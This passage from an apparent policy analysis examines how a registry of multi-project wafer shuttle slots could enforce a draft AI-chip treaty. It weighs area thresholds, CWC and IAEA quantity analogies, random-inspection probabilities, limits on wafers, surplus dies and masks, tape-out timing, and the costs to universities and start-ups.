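The registry therefore has to add up the area and number of copies across each customer's slots. It also needs a total for each design, because several companies could order the same layout. A cheat could still evade both totals. Moving a single wire changes the layout's hash, so the foundry would have to look for similar layouts, not just identical ones. A cheat could also use several front companies with a different layout for each, though that would take more money and involve more people who might reveal the scheme.

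A threshold on each customer's total would also affect honest institutions. CERN and its partners make more than 40 chips a year through Europractice. Suppose each was 2 mm² and as dense as an H100, which is far denser than the 28 nm chip CERN describes. With only 100 dies of each, the year's total would be nearly 10 H100-equivalents. So when a customer passes the threshold, inspectors should start reading its layouts, but the customer should still be allowed to order.

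Splitting an accelerator into very small dies is also awkward. Reaching 16 H100-equivalents would take about 3,300 dies of 4 mm², even if contacts took up no space, and the builder would have to package them, supply them with memory and connect them. The area calculation therefore probably exaggerates the danger from small slots.

### What chemical and nuclear inspectors count as small

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets quantity limits for its most tightly controlled chemicals, which include nerve agents. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives three levels:

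- A laboratory that makes less than 100 g a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes doesn't have to declare its production or accept inspections.
- A facility that makes more than that, up to 10 kg a year, needs its government's approval and is open to inspection.
- A whole country may hold at most one tonne for permitted purposes.

The 100 g limit applies to a laboratory's total for the year, so a laboratory can't stay under it by splitting production into small batches. Research on protection against chemical weapons doesn't qualify for the laboratory exemption, however small the quantity. That exclusion is a precedent for denying the size exemption to declared AI chips.

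The comparison fails in two ways. Exempting laboratories from declarations saves paperwork at thousands of sites, whereas a shuttle's foundry already has a list of every slot. There is a good case for exempting small slots from review, but hardly any for exempting them from registration. The chemical limit also resets each year, but unused dies keep for years, so a customer could collect slightly less than the limit every year and build the cluster later. The registry should therefore keep running totals until inspectors confirm that the dies no longer exist.

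Nuclear inspectors use a "significant quantity", which the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines as roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium of lower enrichment. Like the areas of silicon in the table above, these quantities differ because it takes more of a less potent material to reach the same result.

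The significant quantity is a target for inspectors and doesn't exempt smaller amounts. Inspectors plan their work so that they would probably notice if that much material went missing, whether all at once or in small portions. The IAEA calls taking it in small portions "protracted diversion", which is like splitting a design over several runs. To decide how often to inspect, the agency also considers how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts, which it estimates at 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. Chip inspectors could similarly check finished accelerators more often than bare dies that still need memory and packaging.

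The value set for a significant quantity depends partly on budgets. Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of funds. A chip registry's operators would have the same reason to resist a lower limit, even if the evidence favoured one.

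The analogy is weakest on what the threshold means. The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics and changes slowly, if at all, while the limit of 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues chose depends on chip prices and algorithms, which change much faster. If the computation needed for training kept falling by a factor of three each year, the 4 mm² exemption would have to shrink to about 1.4 mm² after one year and 0.5 mm² after two. By then, all 18 published Europractice chips would be too large for it. A treaty should therefore state the limit in H100-equivalents and let the technical body recalculate the area regularly.

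### How many layouts to open

For small slots, inspectors could still open a few layouts at random. Suppose that one slot in 40 has a false description and they open four. The chance that they pick the false one is

4 ÷ 40 = 10%

If the company does the same on ten runs, the chance of picking at least one false slot is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Getting to 90% takes 22 runs, which would be nearly four years at 16 nm, where Europractice has six TSMC runs a year. Over ten runs, inspectors would open 40 layouts, and on average 39 would belong to customers who had done nothing wrong.

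These figures also assume that inspectors always recognise an accelerator when they see one. If they recognise it only 80% of the time, the chance of detection falls to 8% for one run and 57% for ten.

Random checks are therefore a poor defence against a large accelerator on a single run. Opening every slot above a set area works much better, because it would always lead to a review of a 100 mm² accelerator and would affect only a modest number of honest customers. Five of the 18 published chips are larger than 4 mm², which is equivalent to about 11 slots in a field of 40. All five use 40 nm or older processes, so the share at 16 nm or finer may be lower.

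Inspectors could combine the two methods by opening every slot above 4 mm² on each run and four of the smaller ones at random. A cheat would then have to use small slots. On runs limited to eight wafers, a 4 mm² slot yields at most 2.4 H100-equivalents, so the cheat would need at least seven to exceed 16. With 40 small slots per run, inspectors would have a 52% chance of opening at least one of the seven if they are spread over seven runs, and a 55% chance if they are all on the same run.

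With 25 wafers per run, the cheat needs only three slots and the chance of detection drops to about 28%, so random checks work better if the registry also limits the number of wafers.

### Limits on wafers, dies and masks

A limit of eight wafers would suit an ordinary prototype run, but the order for 3,000 dies in the earlier example needed 50 wafers. The limit would most hurt a small company that wants to sell its first product from a shuttle run, because it would otherwise have to pay for its own masks. The registry could let the foundry exceed the limit if inspectors have read every layout on the mask set. They would need to read all of them because the extra wafers also carry extra copies of everyone else's chips.

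A registry should limit the number of printed copies of each design as well as the number of wafers, because a fab that exposed only one 100 mm² slot of a shared reticle could get nearly 500 H100-equivalents from eight wafers.

#### Surplus dies

Even within the limit, an eight-wafer run can leave hundreds of surplus dies. Inspectors could watch the wafers being sawn, count the dies and check that the surplus is crushed. If two inspectors spent a week on each of TSMC's 120 possible shuttles, the work would occupy five or six people full-time. Fewer people would be needed if inspections covered only processes of 16 nm or finer. Cameras could replace some of the visits. The Chemical Weapons Convention also combines inspections with on-site instruments.

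Honest customers have a reason to object to the immediate destruction of surplus dies, because they can use them to replace chips that break during packaging or testing. Muse's customers can order more dies for six months. If inspectors destroyed the surplus immediately and also sealed the masks, nobody could fill those orders. A customer at 7 nm might have to wait half a year for the next run and pay for a new slot, which costs €121,000 for 5 mm² even at the university price. A fairer rule would keep the surplus under seal for six months and then destroy whatever remains.

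#### Masks

Destroying the masks is a stronger measure than sealing them, but it would leave inspectors with no masks to compare a suspicious die against if one turned up later. Sealed masks preserve the evidence, and the fab can still use them under supervision if a customer needs more chips. Neither measure stops a fab from making a second set from the same data, so the registry would also have to cover the mask shop.

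Inspectors should seal every mask in each set, or at least choose which ones to seal at random after the run. A chip with a missing layer doesn't work, so sealing a few masks would make the rest of the set unusable on its own, but a fab could secretly replace those few far more cheaply than a whole set.

#### Banning large slots

A ban on slots above, say, 25 mm² would force anyone who wanted 16 H100-equivalents to use at least 521 dies instead of 131. It would be simple to enforce because nobody would have to judge what a circuit does.

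However, it would also affect chips that have good reasons to be large. A detector chip from AGH University in Krakow has 128 rows of pixels, each 25 µm wide, so the pixels alone take up 3.2 by 3.2 mm, according to Europractice. A version with twice as many rows and columns would need about 41 mm² for its pixels. Occamy's 73 mm² computing die would also be too large, although more than 600 of these dies would be needed to match one H100 in 16-bit calculations.

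Designers of such chips would have few alternatives. Multi-layer masks from IHP or X-FAB would not help, because those foundries' processes are too old to replace a 7 or 16 nm one. A ban would in effect require a university to buy a mask set that could cost millions. Reading the layout of every large slot gives better protection and costs the customer much less.

### Two days before tape-out

All of this has to fit into the shuttle's timetable. Europractice's 7 nm run in April 2026 left only two days between the final layout deadline, on Easter Sunday, and tape-out. Five of the six 16 nm runs that year allow four days, but these run from Thursday to Monday and include a weekend.

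Nobody can review 40 layouts in two days. The notice periods in the Chemical Weapons Convention would be too long for a shuttle run. States must declare a new production facility 180 days before it starts work, but the 7 nm run had only 105 days between its reservation deadline and tape-out.

Inspectors could start with the trial layout, which was due 27 days before tape-out. Software could then mark the areas that had changed in the final version. A customer who replaced most of the circuit at the last moment would have to wait for the next run, as would a customer from the waiting list who had not already submitted a layout for review.

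Inspections could also continue after tape-out. The foundry could use the last two days only to fix the list of slots and calculate the hash tree, and inspectors could read the layouts during the four months of production. If they found a forbidden design, they could watch the sawing and make sure that its dies were destroyed, while the other customers still received their chips.

Under this arrangement, an honest customer could lose the price of a slot because of a decision made after the masks were, so customers would need a chance to appeal before the dies were destroyed. A government that had decided to break the treaty could also expel the inspectors and keep the wafers. For large slots at the finest processes, where the stakes are highest, it would be safer to require approval before tape-out, even though some customers would miss a run.

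### Universities and small firms

Universities have the most to lose from a badly designed registry. Europractice received designs from 43 countries in 2025, and many of its users could not make chips any other way. Researchers at Newcastle University, who built a chip to stimulate the brain's visual cortex, say the cost and logistics would otherwise have been prohibitive. Small companies depend on shuttles too. In 2023, European companies, mostly small firms and start-ups, submitted 13% of Europractice's designs.

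Even modest fees and delays would matter to these customers. A registration fee of €1,000 per chip would exceed the annual membership fee for an institution that needs only shuttle runs, which is €600. At ETH Zurich, 65 students produced 33 designs in one course, and the teachers sent the five best for manufacture. If a late approval made such a course miss its run, many of the students might leave before the chips arrived.

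Most academic slots are only a few square millimetres, and many use old processes. Under the rules suggested here, the ETH course would have nothing to file, because it uses a 130 nm process. CERN's 28 nm chip would need an entry with its owner, purpose and size, most of which the broker already has. A small design could be selected for a random check only if it used a 16 nm or finer process. If four of a run's 40 small slots were opened, the design's owner would face a check about once every ten runs.

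The reply is less convincing for a start-up developing an AI chip at 7 nm. Its slot would probably be large enough to trigger an automatic review, and the layout may be the most valuable thing the company owns. Even if inspectors read it only on the foundry's computers and took no copy away, the start-up would still have to trust them. University groups that design AI accelerators would be in a similar position. The draft treaty's restrictions on research into more powerful or efficient AI chips might be a bigger problem for both than the paperwork, and they would apply whether or not the chips shared a mask.
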